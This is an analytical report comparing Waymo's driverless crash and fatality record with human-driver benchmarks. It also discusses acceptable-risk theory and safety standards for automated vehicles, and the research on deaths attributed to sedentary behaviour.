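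In Dallas on 7 August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of a Waymo (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*). The Waymo had been travelling at about 24 mph and slowed before it hit him. Police said nobody was at fault (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*).

Two better-known crashes do not belong on this list. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had a person on board to supervise it. In 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a woman about 20 feet in San Francisco after another vehicle threw her in front of it, but she survived.

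Only the first two fatal crashes fall within Waymo's 271.3 million miles, because Dallas is not among the five areas and the crash there happened after June. Waymo's figures can also be used to check whether the press missed any fatal crashes. They imply three crashes with serious injury or worse, one in the Phoenix area and two in San Francisco. The Tempe and Tesla crashes would account for two of these, so there could be at most one more fatal crash, not counting any for which Waymo could not obtain the police report, since it leaves those out of the serious category.

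### Observed and expected fatal crashes

The two fatal crashes should be compared with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo does not make this comparison. It says it has not driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference, so it reports deaths only as part of broader categories.

The insurers' study contains the numbers for a reasonable estimate. In its four urban areas, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 221,992 million miles, not counting motorways:

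4,895 ÷ 221,992 million = 2.2 per 100 million vehicle-miles

expected fatal crashes = 271.3 million × 2.2 ÷ 100 million = 6.0

This rate counts each vehicle in a fatal crash, as a fleet's record does, so it avoids the mismatch between counting deaths and counting vehicles. It also includes vehicles whose drivers did nothing wrong, so it would be a mistake to drop the two Waymo crashes from the count because other people caused them.

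Two crashes is a third of the six expected at the human rate, but small counts vary a lot by chance. The usual way to allow for this is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events are rare and independent. If two crashes happened, the 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run average over this distance runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by the expected 6.0 gives a range from 96 percent below the human rate to 21 percent above it.

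With an average of 6.0 fatal crashes, human drivers would do as well by luck, having two or fewer, about 6 percent of the time. That percentage depends on the benchmark used to calculate the average.

| Human benchmark | Fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles | Expected in 271.3 million miles | Chance of two or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four urban areas, all vehicles, 2021–2024 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 6% |
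| The same areas, passenger vehicles only (estimate) | 1.85 | 5.0 | 12% |
| United States, all roads and vehicles, 2024 | 1.69 | 4.6 | 16% |

The second row uses national figures for passenger vehicles, which accounted for about 75 percent of drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 and cover at least 90 percent of urban miles. This row is probably the fairest of the three, because all Waymo's cars are passenger vehicles.

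Even 5.0 may be too high. The national death rate was roughly a tenth lower in 2025 than over the years of the insurers' study, and Waymo drove most of its miles in 2025 and 2026. About 20 percent of the human drivers' crashes also happened where the speed limit was above 45 mph, compared with none of Waymo's, and crashes at high speed are more likely to kill. On the other hand, it was dark in 41 percent of Waymo's crashes and 27 percent of the human drivers', so Waymo's cars may do more of their driving at night, when human drivers have more crashes. That would raise the figure.

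The record therefore suggests that driverless cars have been involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would have been, but their underlying rate could still be equal or slightly higher. A much higher rate is unlikely. At twice the rate in the first row, about 12 fatal crashes would be expected, and two or fewer would be extremely improbable.

How soon the question could be settled depends on how many more people die. The zero-event rule can be extended to cover fatal crashes by replacing 3.0 with a larger number, which rises with each crash. These distances are calculated with the rate of 2.2.

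| Fatal crashes so far | Number that replaces 3.0 | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 352 million |

At the end of June, Waymo was about 15 million miles, or less than a month's driving, short of the distance required with two fatal crashes. But each further fatal crash adds about 70 million miles to that distance, and with the passenger-vehicle rate of 1.85, even two crashes would require 340 million. A result that one more crash could reverse is weak evidence. If the cars halve the rate of fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock's formula suggests that about 560 million miles would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027 at its mid-2026 pace.

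### From fewer injuries to fewer deaths

Deaths are too rare to compare directly, and they may not fall by as much as injuries do, but there are good reasons to expect at least some fall. A large share of fatal crashes involve drunk or speeding drivers, whereas a driverless car can't be driven drunk, and Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. A simulation by the developer is weaker evidence than a road record, because the result depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

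The road record allows a rough test of whether fatal crashes have fallen as much as less severe ones. If they had fallen by 82 percent, like injury crashes, the expected number would be 1.1 instead of 6.0. The chance of two or more would then be about 29 percent, so the two on record are consistent with that reduction. If fatal crashes had fallen by 95 percent, like serious crashes, the expected number would be 0.3, and the chance of two or more would be only about 4 percent. The 95 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to deaths, though two crashes are too few to tell much about any figure in between.

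The crashes in the serious category raise the same doubt. For human drivers, about one in ten serious crashes would be fatal, judging by the 58 serious crashes in Waymo's benchmark and the 6.0 fatal ones expected from the insurers' data. For Waymo, apparently two of the three were fatal. That may be bad luck, but another explanation is plausible. Careful software can prevent nearly all the crashes its car would otherwise cause, but it has less control over whether a speeding car hits it from behind or another vehicle throws a person into its path. Crashes caused by others would then make up a larger share of those that remain, and some of them are very violent.

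Waymo's figures by crash type show the same pattern. Its cars had 23 injury crashes that followed an earlier collision between other road users, compared with 55 in the benchmark. For secondary crashes in which an airbag inflated, the numbers were 19 and 30, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a secondary crash in Los Angeles in July 2026, when a car hit a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo. The pedestrian was seriously injured. A human driver in the Waymo's position might have done no better.

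The result is more favourable to the cars when we consider who started each crash. None of the three fatal crashes began with a Waymo running into someone. If human drivers would have started half of the six fatal crashes they were expected to be involved in, a fleet that drove like them would have started three on average, and the chance of it starting none would be 5 percent. With an expected total of 4.5 crashes instead of six, that chance would be about 11 percent. The one-half is an assumption, and some of the accounts come from Waymo, but this is the strongest sign in the fatal crashes themselves that the software drives better than people do.

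### Empty cars, extra miles and crashes without contact

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the insurers' study (31 of 64) had nobody inside to injure when they crashed. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of those with occupied ones. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which airbags inflated fell by as much as crashes with injuries. This reply is convincing for crashes in general but less so for deaths, because many of the people who die in ordinary cars are the drivers, and a driverless car has no driver who could die. Teoh and colleagues regard the lack of occupants as a statistical bias but accept that it may also be a real benefit to the population.

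Driverless taxis also replace fewer human miles than they drive, because they travel empty to reach passengers. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty, as the crash figures loosely suggest, each trip would take twice the distance it would if the passenger drove. The reduction in injury crashes compared with people driving themselves would then be 64 percent, not 82, and the expected number of fatal crashes would fall from 6.0 to 3.0, compared with two observed. A comparison with ordinary taxis would need a smaller adjustment, because they also drive around empty.

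Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total travel by more than 80 percent to cause a net rise in crashes. Its case is stronger for miles that replace human driving, because at 18 percent of the human injury crash rate, the cars could drive 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. The argument fails for passengers who would otherwise have taken a train, because their miles add some risk without replacing any human driving.

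A third gap is crashes that a driverless car helps to cause without touching anyone. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not approved for motorways took a wrong turn onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. After more than two minutes, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, but its comparison with human drivers excludes crashes in which the Waymo made no contact. Police records also omit vehicles that made no contact, so the same exclusion applies to both sides. It could still favour driverless cars if they stop in dangerous places more often than people do.

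In most of the mistakes that Understanding AI found, the car stopped where it shouldn't or stayed stopped too long. The rates so far don't show that other drivers hit the cars from behind more often, though sudden braking might also cause such crashes. In the insurers' study, Waymo's cars were rear-ended in two-vehicle crashes 40 percent less often per mile than human-driven cars, although the estimate's uncertainty range just includes no difference.

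### Motorways, snow, rural roads and other companies

These results don't apply directly to motorways, because both studies exclude them. Waymo says it has driven too few motorway miles for a separate comparison. Motorways have fewer deaths per mile, so proving an improvement there takes more miles. At the 2025 death rate of 0.48 per 100 million miles on urban interstates, a fleet would need to drive about 620 million miles without a death to pass the zero-event test. The dangers also differ, because a car that stops when it can't handle a situation is a much greater hazard where other traffic is moving at 65 mph. Waymo (2026) announced in August that it would soon begin driverless tests on motorways in Dallas.

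The record is also of little use for judging safety in snow, since none of the five areas gets much. It doesn't cover ordinary rural roads, which have the highest death rates, so the data can't show whether driverless cars would achieve a large part of the possible saving in lives.

The results apply only to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that it is impossible to know how common crashes are among other companies' cars, because those companies don't publish their mileage. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 police-reportable crashes before the company stopped running them in October 2023. The researchers judged Cruise's cars the likely or possible main contributor in 22 percent of those crashes, compared with 16 percent for Waymo. Without mileage, those shares don't show which fleet crashed more often. Tesla removes the descriptions of its crashes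 from the public reports, so outsiders can't tell what happened.

Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver in China, but the government publishes no crash data. In early April its cars appear to have shut down across Wuhan, some of them on motorways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A failure like this would also undermine the Poisson calculation, which assumes that crashes happen independently. Cars that share software can all make the same mistake at the same time, which thousands of human drivers do not do. Years of good results would give little warning of such a fault.

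## Whether being safer than human drivers is enough

If a driverless fleet drove enough miles to prove that it kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do, many people would call it safe enough, because the public already puts up with the larger risk of human driving. Engineers and psychologists have argued about this kind of reasoning since 1969, when the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use accident records to calculate how much risk society accepts.

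### Starr's formulas and the lists that followed

Starr assumed that national accident records reveal consistent patterns in the deaths people accept from technology, and that these preferences last long enough to predict future ones (quoted in Otway and Cohen's *Revealed Preferences*, 1975). He plotted the estimated risk of several activities against their monetary value. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those they don't, and that the risk they accept grows with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes eight times the risk acceptable. He suggested that people use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks. He also estimated that conventional electricity killed about four people a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and used that figure as a test for nuclear plants.

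Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with Starr's data and got different formulas. Starr had compared miners' accident rates with their whole wage. After Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour as ordinary pay for the work, the risk rose roughly linearly with the remaining wage. For activities people choose, the best fit had risk rising with the 1.8 power of the benefit, rather than Starr's third power. For activities people don't choose, it was about the sixth power, but that curve had only three usable points. The two curves crossed, so they weren't separated by a constant factor of 1,000. Starr also valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, while another reasonable method gave $100. Under the cube rule, that tenfold difference would change the acceptable risk a thousandfold.

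One of the three points was the car, which Starr had classed as an involuntary risk, although most people would say they choose to drive. He noticed that car travel had become almost universal as its risk fell close to the risk from disease, and he thought this probably reflected a real judgement by society. Otway and Cohen point out that incomes rose about fourfold while car travel rose about sevenfold, so people may simply have become able to afford cars. Starr had attached caveats to his results, and Otway and Cohen were mainly worried about readers who treated his formulas as laws of behaviour.

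In the 1970s the argument also took a simpler form, a list of activities ranked by the chance of death. Such lists usually leave out benefits, which Starr had tried to weigh. Howard's micromort, which The Salt Lake Tribune's *How deadly are various activities* dates to 1979, made the lists easy to compile. *Estimating everyday risk* (Keage and Loetscher, 2018) uses a list in which walking 27 miles, cycling 28, driving 333 and riding a motorbike 7 each carry a risk of one micromort. The Tribune puts the driving distance at about 240 miles. Someone defending a new technology can then argue that a risk of one micromort must be acceptable, since anyone who drives 333 miles accepts the same risk. That conclusion follows only if the chance of death is all that matters about a risk.

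### Choice, control, benefit and who gets hurt

According to Fischhoff (1994) in *Acceptable Risk*, people choose between courses of action that carry risks, rather than accepting or rejecting the risks in isolation. A driver may take an extra risk to overtake a slow car, then put off the trip home until well after the bars close to avoid drunk drivers. Neither decision reveals a fixed level of risk that the driver finds acceptable, because each depends on what the driver gains and on the drawbacks of the alternatives.

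The risks that people set beside driverless cars differ in all these respects.

| | Does the person choose it? | Can they reduce the risk? | Who benefits? | Who can get hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling at home | Hardly, since everyone has to live somewhere | Partly, for example with handrails | The person at home | Mostly the same person |
| Taking an overdose | Partly, but addiction limits the choice | Partly, but users may not know a drug's strength | The user | Mostly the user |
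| Driving oneself | Usually, though some have no other way to get to work | Yes, by slowing down and staying sober | The driver | The driver and others |
| Riding in a driverless car | Yes, if other transport is available | Only by wearing a belt or not riding | The passenger and the company | The passenger and others |
| Walking near a driverless car | No | A little, by crossing carefully | Mostly other people | The pedestrian |

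The last two rows can describe the same car on the same street. The passenger has chosen the risk and gets a ride in return. The pedestrian has not chosen it and gets no ride, but does benefit if the car replaces a more dangerous human driver. So even people who will never ride in a driverless car have a reason to compare it with human driving.

Accidents at home are a poor benchmark for the risk that self-driving cars pose to pedestrians. Poisoning kills nearly twice as many Americans as traffic does, but a pedestrian who takes no drugs hasn't agreed to a risk of that size just because other people take them. Falls are a poor comparison too, because an old woman who falls on her own stairs was using them herself, while a pedestrian can be killed by a car that someone else is using.

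People may also never have accepted the familiar risks. Goodall sees some acceptance in the lack of a requirement for new cars to have speed limiters or alcohol detectors, which could prevent much speeding and drunk driving. But police enforce the laws against both, and health departments spend money on preventing overdoses and falls. In the late 1970s Fischhoff, the psychologist Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters about 30 activities and technologies, and the members generally judged the current risks too high. Starr's records therefore showed which risks people lived with, perhaps in many cases unwillingly.

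Fischhoff proposes a different test, under which a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires only that the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Taken literally, Fischhoff's test would rule out a technology that helps millions if its risks outweighed its benefits for one person. He concedes that nobody can interview everyone about everything, and would settle for the kinds of trade-off that most people would accept if they understood them.

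### Standards from the average driver to lightning

Most regulators have avoided setting a number for how safe a self-driving car must be. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) notes that a 2022 European Union regulation leaves manufacturers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the safety of a "competent and careful" human driver, according to *Ten Times Safer* (2026), an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes. In the United States, NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", but no federal regulator has to approve a car before it goes on sale.

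In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving held that licensing automated systems was justifiable only if they promised less harm than human drivers, "in other words a positive balance of risks". *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that the German car industry has since made this its main guide to acceptable safety. The rule sets no margin, so a reduction of 1 percent would pass. The result also depends on whose driving is the baseline. German roads had 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or about 0.64 per 100 million miles. That is little more than half the US rate for 2024, so the same car could meet the standard in the US and fail it in Germany.

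Goodall argues that a self-driving car that merely drives legally should crash no more often than his careful driver, who has a third fewer crashes than average. He considers buses the most suitable benchmark among other kinds of transport, because they use the same streets and have trained drivers and regular inspections. But buses protect their passengers far better than the people around them, so requiring a self-driving car to be as safe as a bus would set a strict standard for passengers and a lax one for pedestrians.

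Engineers at Ford derived a much stricter target from commercial aviation. In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019) started from the 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per vehicle-mile on US commercial flights between 2010 and 2015. Fatal road crashes killed 1.09 people each on average, so they divided by 1.09 and rounded down to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per vehicle-mile. They then assumed that one failure in 100 would cause a fatal crash, and split the permitted failures equally between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle:

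2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile = 1/100 × (10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸) failures per mile

Reid and colleagues call this a hundredfold improvement, but the US road death rate they cite, 1.18 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, is only 47 times the aviation rate. The target is also less demanding than it sounds, because an airliner carries far more people than a car. A car with the same death rate per vehicle-mile would be much more dangerous for each passenger than an airliner.

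Natural hazards such as lightning set the strictest benchmark for self-driving cars, but they are a poor guide to how much risk people should accept from a useful machine. Unlike lightning, cars take people to work, and companies make them, sell them and can redesign them. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, assume that people will want machines to fail 10 to 100 times less often than humans, though they admit that they have no deeper justification for those numbers. A hundredfold cut in Germany's 3,046 road deaths in 2019 would leave about 30 a year. Lightning kills about 4 people a year there, so matching it would take a cut of about 760 times.

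The table applies these standards to US traffic in 2024, using the 39,254 deaths in NHTSA's register. Two of the levels, four to five times safer and a hundred times safer, come from a survey by Liu and colleagues. The level of ten times safer comes from Families for Safe Streets, a group founded by people whose relatives died or were seriously injured in crashes.

| Standard | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles | US deaths a year if all traffic met it |
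|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 1.19 | 39,300 |
| Positive balance of risks | Anything below 1.19 | Fewer than 39,300 |
| Careful driver, if deaths fell as much as crashes | 0.79 | 26,000 |
| Four to five times safer | 0.24 to 0.30 | 7,900 to 9,800 |
| Ten times safer | 0.12 | 3,900 |
| Ford's target from aviation | 0.022 | 720 |
| A hundred times safer | 0.012 | 390 |
| Lightning, about 760 times safer | 0.0016 | 50 |

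The strictest standards are also the hardest to check. By the zero-event rule, a fleet would have to drive 15 billion miles without a fatal crash to show that it met Ford's target. Waymo would need more than 70 years to drive that far at its mid-2026 pace. Such a target can help engineers decide how reliable each part has to be, but a regulator couldn't use it to judge a fleet's record.

### Asking people what they would accept

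Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 residents of Tianjin, China, what traffic risk they would accept, half of them for self-driving cars and half for cars with human drivers. Each scenario gave the risk as one death per a given number of vehicle-kilometres or people, and respondents chose one of four answers, from "never accept" to "fully accept". Respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, according to the Society for Risk Analysis's *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018). The researchers proposed calling that level tolerable, and a risk one hundredth of the current traffic risk "broadly acceptable".

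Goodall reports that the rates half of each group would accept were 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers and 0.028 for automated cars. The actual US rate is about six times the rate accepted for human drivers, so most of these respondents would apparently have rejected human driving too. This weakens any argument that people accept the present risk.

However, the wording of the survey makes the answers hard to interpret. The instructions gave the US rate as 1.7 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, which Goodall found to be about a quarter of the real rate. Half the respondents wanted automated cars to be 98 percent safer than today's drivers if safety is measured against the real rate, or 90 percent safer if it is measured against the rate in the instructions. By the second measure, they wanted human drivers to be only 27 percent safer. Goodall also doubts that answers from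 Tianjin apply to Americans, because attitudes to risk differ between cultures.

The choice of unit seems to have made an even larger difference. Half the respondents accepted a risk from self-driving cars of about 0.05 deaths per 100,000 people when asked about deaths per head of population. That is about 230 times lower than the US traffic death rate in 2024, by NHTSA's count. The rate they accepted per mile is only about 43 times lower than the corresponding US rate. People with a firm idea of acceptable risk would have given more consistent answers, so many respondents were probably guessing at numbers too small to picture.

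To avoid tiny numbers, Nees asked 504 people online to rank drivers' safety by percentile. Goodall reports that 81 percent placed themselves above the median driver, and the median respondent claimed to be safer than 74 percent of drivers. Two-thirds wanted a self-driving car to be safer than themselves before it could use public streets, and the median respondent wanted it to rank 8.7 percentile points higher. Most people would therefore consider a car as safe as the average driver less safe than their own driving, though many of them would be wrong.

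Safety targets expressed as percentiles of human drivers are also hard to interpret. Goodall imagines a driver at the 40th percentile who claims to be at the 70th and wants a car at the 90th. This driver may want a car that really is at the 90th percentile, or one that is 20 points better than they are, which would put it at the 60th. Most respondents asked for a car between the 95th and 99th percentiles, but nobody has the data to convert that range into a crash rate. In the naturalistic study that Goodall used, 3,546 drivers had 1,148 crashes between them, so at least two-thirds had none, and a car would have to avoid every crash to match them.

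Keage and Loetscher tested how well people judge the risk of death from different activities. They asked 284 people to place 20 activities on a line from "very low risk of death" to "very high risk of death", then compared the placements with the activities' micromorts. People tended to rate the deadlier activities higher, but misjudged how much deadlier they were. On average, they rated climbing Everest as about nine times as risky as a 27-mile walk, according to the Tribune, but it is 12,000 times as deadly based on Keage and Loetscher's list.

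Part of that error may come from the test. The line was 800 pixels long, so even with Everest at the far end, the correct position for a walk would have been less than a tenth of a pixel from the start. People also gave higher risk ratings to activities they hadn't tried, and this finding matters more for driverless cars. If it applies to new technology, driverless cars will seem more dangerous to people who have never ridden in one. This finding also weakens Starr's method, since people who misjudge the size of a risk haven't knowingly accepted it.

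### Fewer deaths in total, more among pedestrians

All the standards in the table use a single total, which can hide who dies. Goodall gives the example of an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but he thinks it may still be unacceptable.

Spread evenly over the US population, this change would lower each person's yearly risk as a car occupant by about 2.9 micromorts and raise their risk as a pedestrian by about 0.3. Most people both ride and walk, so most would be safer and could welcome the car out of pure self-interest. The car would fail Fischhoff's test because people who walk a lot and seldom ride, such as those too poor to own a car, would face more danger so that others could be safer. A 2020 report for the European Commission recommended ruling out such trades, so that no category of road user would face a greater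 risk even if total harm fell.

Koopman and Widen regard being safer than human drivers overall as necessary but not sufficient. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but whose remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, but every remaining one happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. Deaths that follow a pattern like this often point to a fault that the developer could fix at reasonable cost, and a reduction in total deaths is a weak excuse for not fixing it.

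The law already judges human drivers on particular acts rather than their overall record. Someone who runs a red light and kills a pedestrian can't escape blame by pointing to 40 years of safe driving. US regulators also tend to act on particular faults rather than overall crash rates. Tesla, for example, had to recall cars whose software let them roll through stop signs.

A self-driving fleet can also have fewer deaths than human drivers even if its software drives worse than people do. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet with 10 percent fewer deaths, where the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older human-driven cars lack. Even fewer people would die if humans drove the fleet's cars with the same braking system. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy" because the brakes make up for the harm the software adds.

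Protecting every group from added risk can also lead to more deaths overall. If the developer in Goodall's example had no way to fix the danger to pedestrians, banning the car would save 100 pedestrians, but 1,000 occupants would die whom the car would have saved. A ban is much easier to defend when a fix exists, because the choice is then between releasing the car now and releasing a fixed version slightly later.

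### What waiting costs

Human drivers keep having fatal crashes while developers work towards a stricter standard. In 2017 the RAND researchers Kalra and Groves modelled the effect of this delay and found that releasing cars when they were only somewhat safer than human drivers would save more lives over thirty years than waiting for a 75 or 90 percent improvement. Koopman and Widen say the RAND report popularised the idea that a car 10 percent better than human drivers is good enough to release.

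It is hard to confirm that a car is 10 percent safer than human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet would have to drive about 50 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing a reduction in deaths that small. Until then, a regulator who released the car might be allowing more deaths. Koopman and Widen add that early release can expose today's road users to extra danger for the benefit of future ones, and that the industry could lose the public's trust if it pursued a lower total number of deaths and neglected everything else.

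In June 2026, Families for Safe Streets proposed a compromise called the "Gain & Guard Rule". The group's *Safety First, Always* would require automated vehicles to cut rates of deaths, injuries and crashes at least tenfold on average before full commercial release. The vehicles also could not increase those rates in any operating environment, meaning a set of places, road types and conditions where a company may run them. Less safe cars could still operate in supervised pilot stages, with example thresholds of twice and four times as safe. In Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, the group calls the tenfold level a minimum that should eventually rise to a hundredfold.

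The second half of the rule applies to each environment rather than to each group of people, so Goodall's car could pass it if total deaths fell in every environment, even though more pedestrians died. The framework separately requires cars to detect people equally well whatever their skin tone, age, body type or mobility device. This would prevent one cause of unequal risk, but it wouldn't directly limit pedestrian deaths.

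Changing Lanes, whose author contributed to the framework, suggests that Waymo already meets the tenfold standard. The Waymo figures it cites, from about 220 million miles, support this only for serious crashes, which are down 94 percent, or about seventeenfold. Injury crashes are down 82 percent, a five- to sixfold improvement, and Waymo has too few fatal crashes to show a tenfold reduction in deaths. Under the rule as written, Waymo would still be in the pilot stages.

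Changing Lanes also warns that regulators will struggle to measure deaths separately in each environment. Even with no fatal crashes, a fleet would need about 136 million miles in each one, and Waymo has driven only 21 million in Austin. The article proposes judging safety in each environment by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations instead, which would work much sooner. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 80 injury crashes over 21 million miles, enough for a clear comparison.

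Whether the tenfold rule would save lives depends on how safe the cars it delays are. At the 2024 rate, 1,190 people die for every 100 billion miles of driving. A car four times as safe as human drivers would reduce that to about 300, and one ten times as safe to about 120. Delaying the fourfold car therefore means about 890 more deaths for every 100 billion miles of human driving it could have replaced, while replacing it with the tenfold car would prevent only about 180 more over the same distance. To break even, the rule would have to bring the tenfold car forward by about five years for each year it delays the fourfold car. If the delayed car were only 10 percent safer than human drivers, about six weeks for each year of delay would be enough.

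## Sitting, inactivity and how automated travel could change them

Researchers can only estimate the excess deaths from sitting by comparing large groups, because they can't identify each one as they can a traffic death. If a man who worked at a desk and spent his evenings watching television dies of a heart attack at 68, his death certificate gives heart disease as the underlying cause, and nobody can tell whether he would have lived longer if he had sat less. In most such comparisons, people who sit a lot die somewhat more often of heart disease and cancer than people who sit less. Inactivity also contributes to diabetes.

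Sitting and inactivity are different. *Incorporating active commuting into daily life*, a review of research on electric bicycles, defines sedentary behaviour as any waking time spent sitting, reclining or lying while using no more than 1.5 METs, or 1.5 times the energy a body uses at rest. Physical inactivity means falling short of the World Health Organization's guideline of 150 to 300 minutes of moderate activity a week, or 75 to 150 minutes of vigorous activity. An accountant who runs before work can therefore be active but sedentary, while a shop assistant who stands all day may be inactive without being sedentary if she takes no exercise. Driverless cars could increase both sitting and inactivity by adding time in a seat and replacing walks.

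### Estimating deaths that no certificate records

The *population attributable fraction* is the share of all deaths in a period that would not have happened then if nobody had a harmful habit:

attributable fraction = p × (HR − 1) ÷ (1 + p × (HR − 1))

Here *p* is the share of people with the habit, and HR is the hazard ratio, their death rate divided by everyone else's.

Suppose 4,000 of a town's 10,000 adults sit for most of the day. In one year 1.25 percent of them die, compared with 1 percent of the other 6,000, so the hazard ratio is 1.25. The town has 50 + 60 = 110 deaths. If the heavy sitters had died at the same rate as everyone else, it would have had 100. The fraction is therefore 10 out of 110:

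0.4 × 0.25 ÷ (1 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.1 ÷ 1.1 = 9.1%

Nobody could say which 10 of the 50 heavy sitters who died make up the excess. Those ten would have died eventually anyway, so the fraction counts early deaths but doesn't show how early they were. It also assumes that sitting causes the whole difference. If the heavy sitters smoked more than their neighbours and the true ratio for sitting was only 1.10, the fraction would drop to 3.8 percent.

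### What the cohorts found

The hazard ratios come from cohort studies, which record people's habits and then count deaths over the following years. *Amount of time spent in sedentary behaviors and cause-specific mortality* (2012), one of the largest on this subject, used the NIH-AARP study of Americans aged 50 to 71. It excluded anyone who reported cancer, heart disease or lung disease at the start, followed the other 240,819 for 8.5 years, and adjusted for age, sex, education, smoking, diet, race and exercise.

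Other studies used movement sensors. Participants in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a federal survey, wore an accelerometer for up to a week. *Association of Sedentary Time with Mortality* followed 1,906 participants aged 50 or over for an average of 2.8 years. *Accelerometer-measured dose-response for physical activity, sedentary time, and mortality in US adults* (2016) followed 4,840 participants for 6.6 years.

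A third kind of study adds up the hours that people report for separate activities. One such study, summarised by the website 2 Minute Medicine, counted time at a computer, watching television and driving among 490,659 members of UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. It also analysed questionnaires from 33,534 NHANES participants.

| Data | Groups compared | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
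|---|---|---|
| NIH-AARP | Television for 7 or more hours a day, against under 1 | 1.61 (1.47–1.76) |
| NHANES sensors, 1,906 people | Most sedentary quarter, against the least | 5.94 (2.49–14.15) |
| NHANES sensors, 4,840 people | 10 sedentary hours a day, against 6 | 1.29 (1.1–1.5) |
| UK Biobank questionnaires | Over 8 sedentary hours a day, against under 5 | 1.14 (1.10–1.19) |
| NHANES questionnaires | Over 8 sedentary hours a day, against under 5 | 1.70 (1.53–1.88) |

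(2 Minute Medicine prints the UK Biobank ratio as 1.412, which lies outside its own interval. The middle of the interval is 1.142, so two digits have probably changed places.)

The ratio of 5.94 is almost certainly far too high. It is based on 145 deaths, and because the follow-up was so short, many of those people may already have been ill when they wore the sensor. The larger NHANES study used the same survey over more years, included 700 deaths and found a much smaller difference, although it compared less extreme groups.

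The UK Biobank result is weak evidence about driving in particular. In another analysis of the same volunteers, people reported an average of 2.8 hours of television, 1.0 hour of leisure computer use and 0.9 hours of driving a day. Driving made up about a fifth of the total, and someone could exceed eight hours while hardly driving at all.

The best recent population-wide estimate comes from *Deaths potentially averted by small changes in physical activity and sedentary time* (Ding and colleagues, 2026). Ding and colleagues pooled individual sensor data on 40,327 people in seven Norwegian, Swedish and US cohorts, of whom 4,895 died, and separately analysed 94,719 UK Biobank members. They calculated *potential impact fractions*, which resemble attributable fractions but estimate the effect of changing a habit slightly instead of removing it completely.

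If everyone except the most active fifth sat for 30 minutes less a day, 7.3 percent fewer people might die over the follow-up period (4.5 percent in UK Biobank). According to The Lancet's press release for the study, *Two studies on reductions in mortality from small changes lifestyle changes* (2026), people in this group were sedentary for about 10 hours a day on average, and sitting an hour less would bring the reduction to 13 percent.

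### How the risk rises, and how far exercise offsets it

The NIH-AARP result works out to about 7 percent more deaths for each extra daily hour of television, if the risk rises by the same proportion with every hour. The larger NHANES sensor study gives almost the same figure for each sedentary hour. But the risk does not seem to rise evenly. In the NHANES study, sedentary time made no difference to death rates among people who moved for more than about 5.8 hours a day, counting light activity such as housework.

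Ding and colleagues' results also suggest that the danger is greatest for the least active people. If only the least active fifth sat for half an hour less, that would account for 3.0 of the 7.3 percentage points. Per person, that is about twice the benefit for the other three-fifths who would make the change. Some of the difference is probably because the least active are older or sicker and so have more deaths to prevent.

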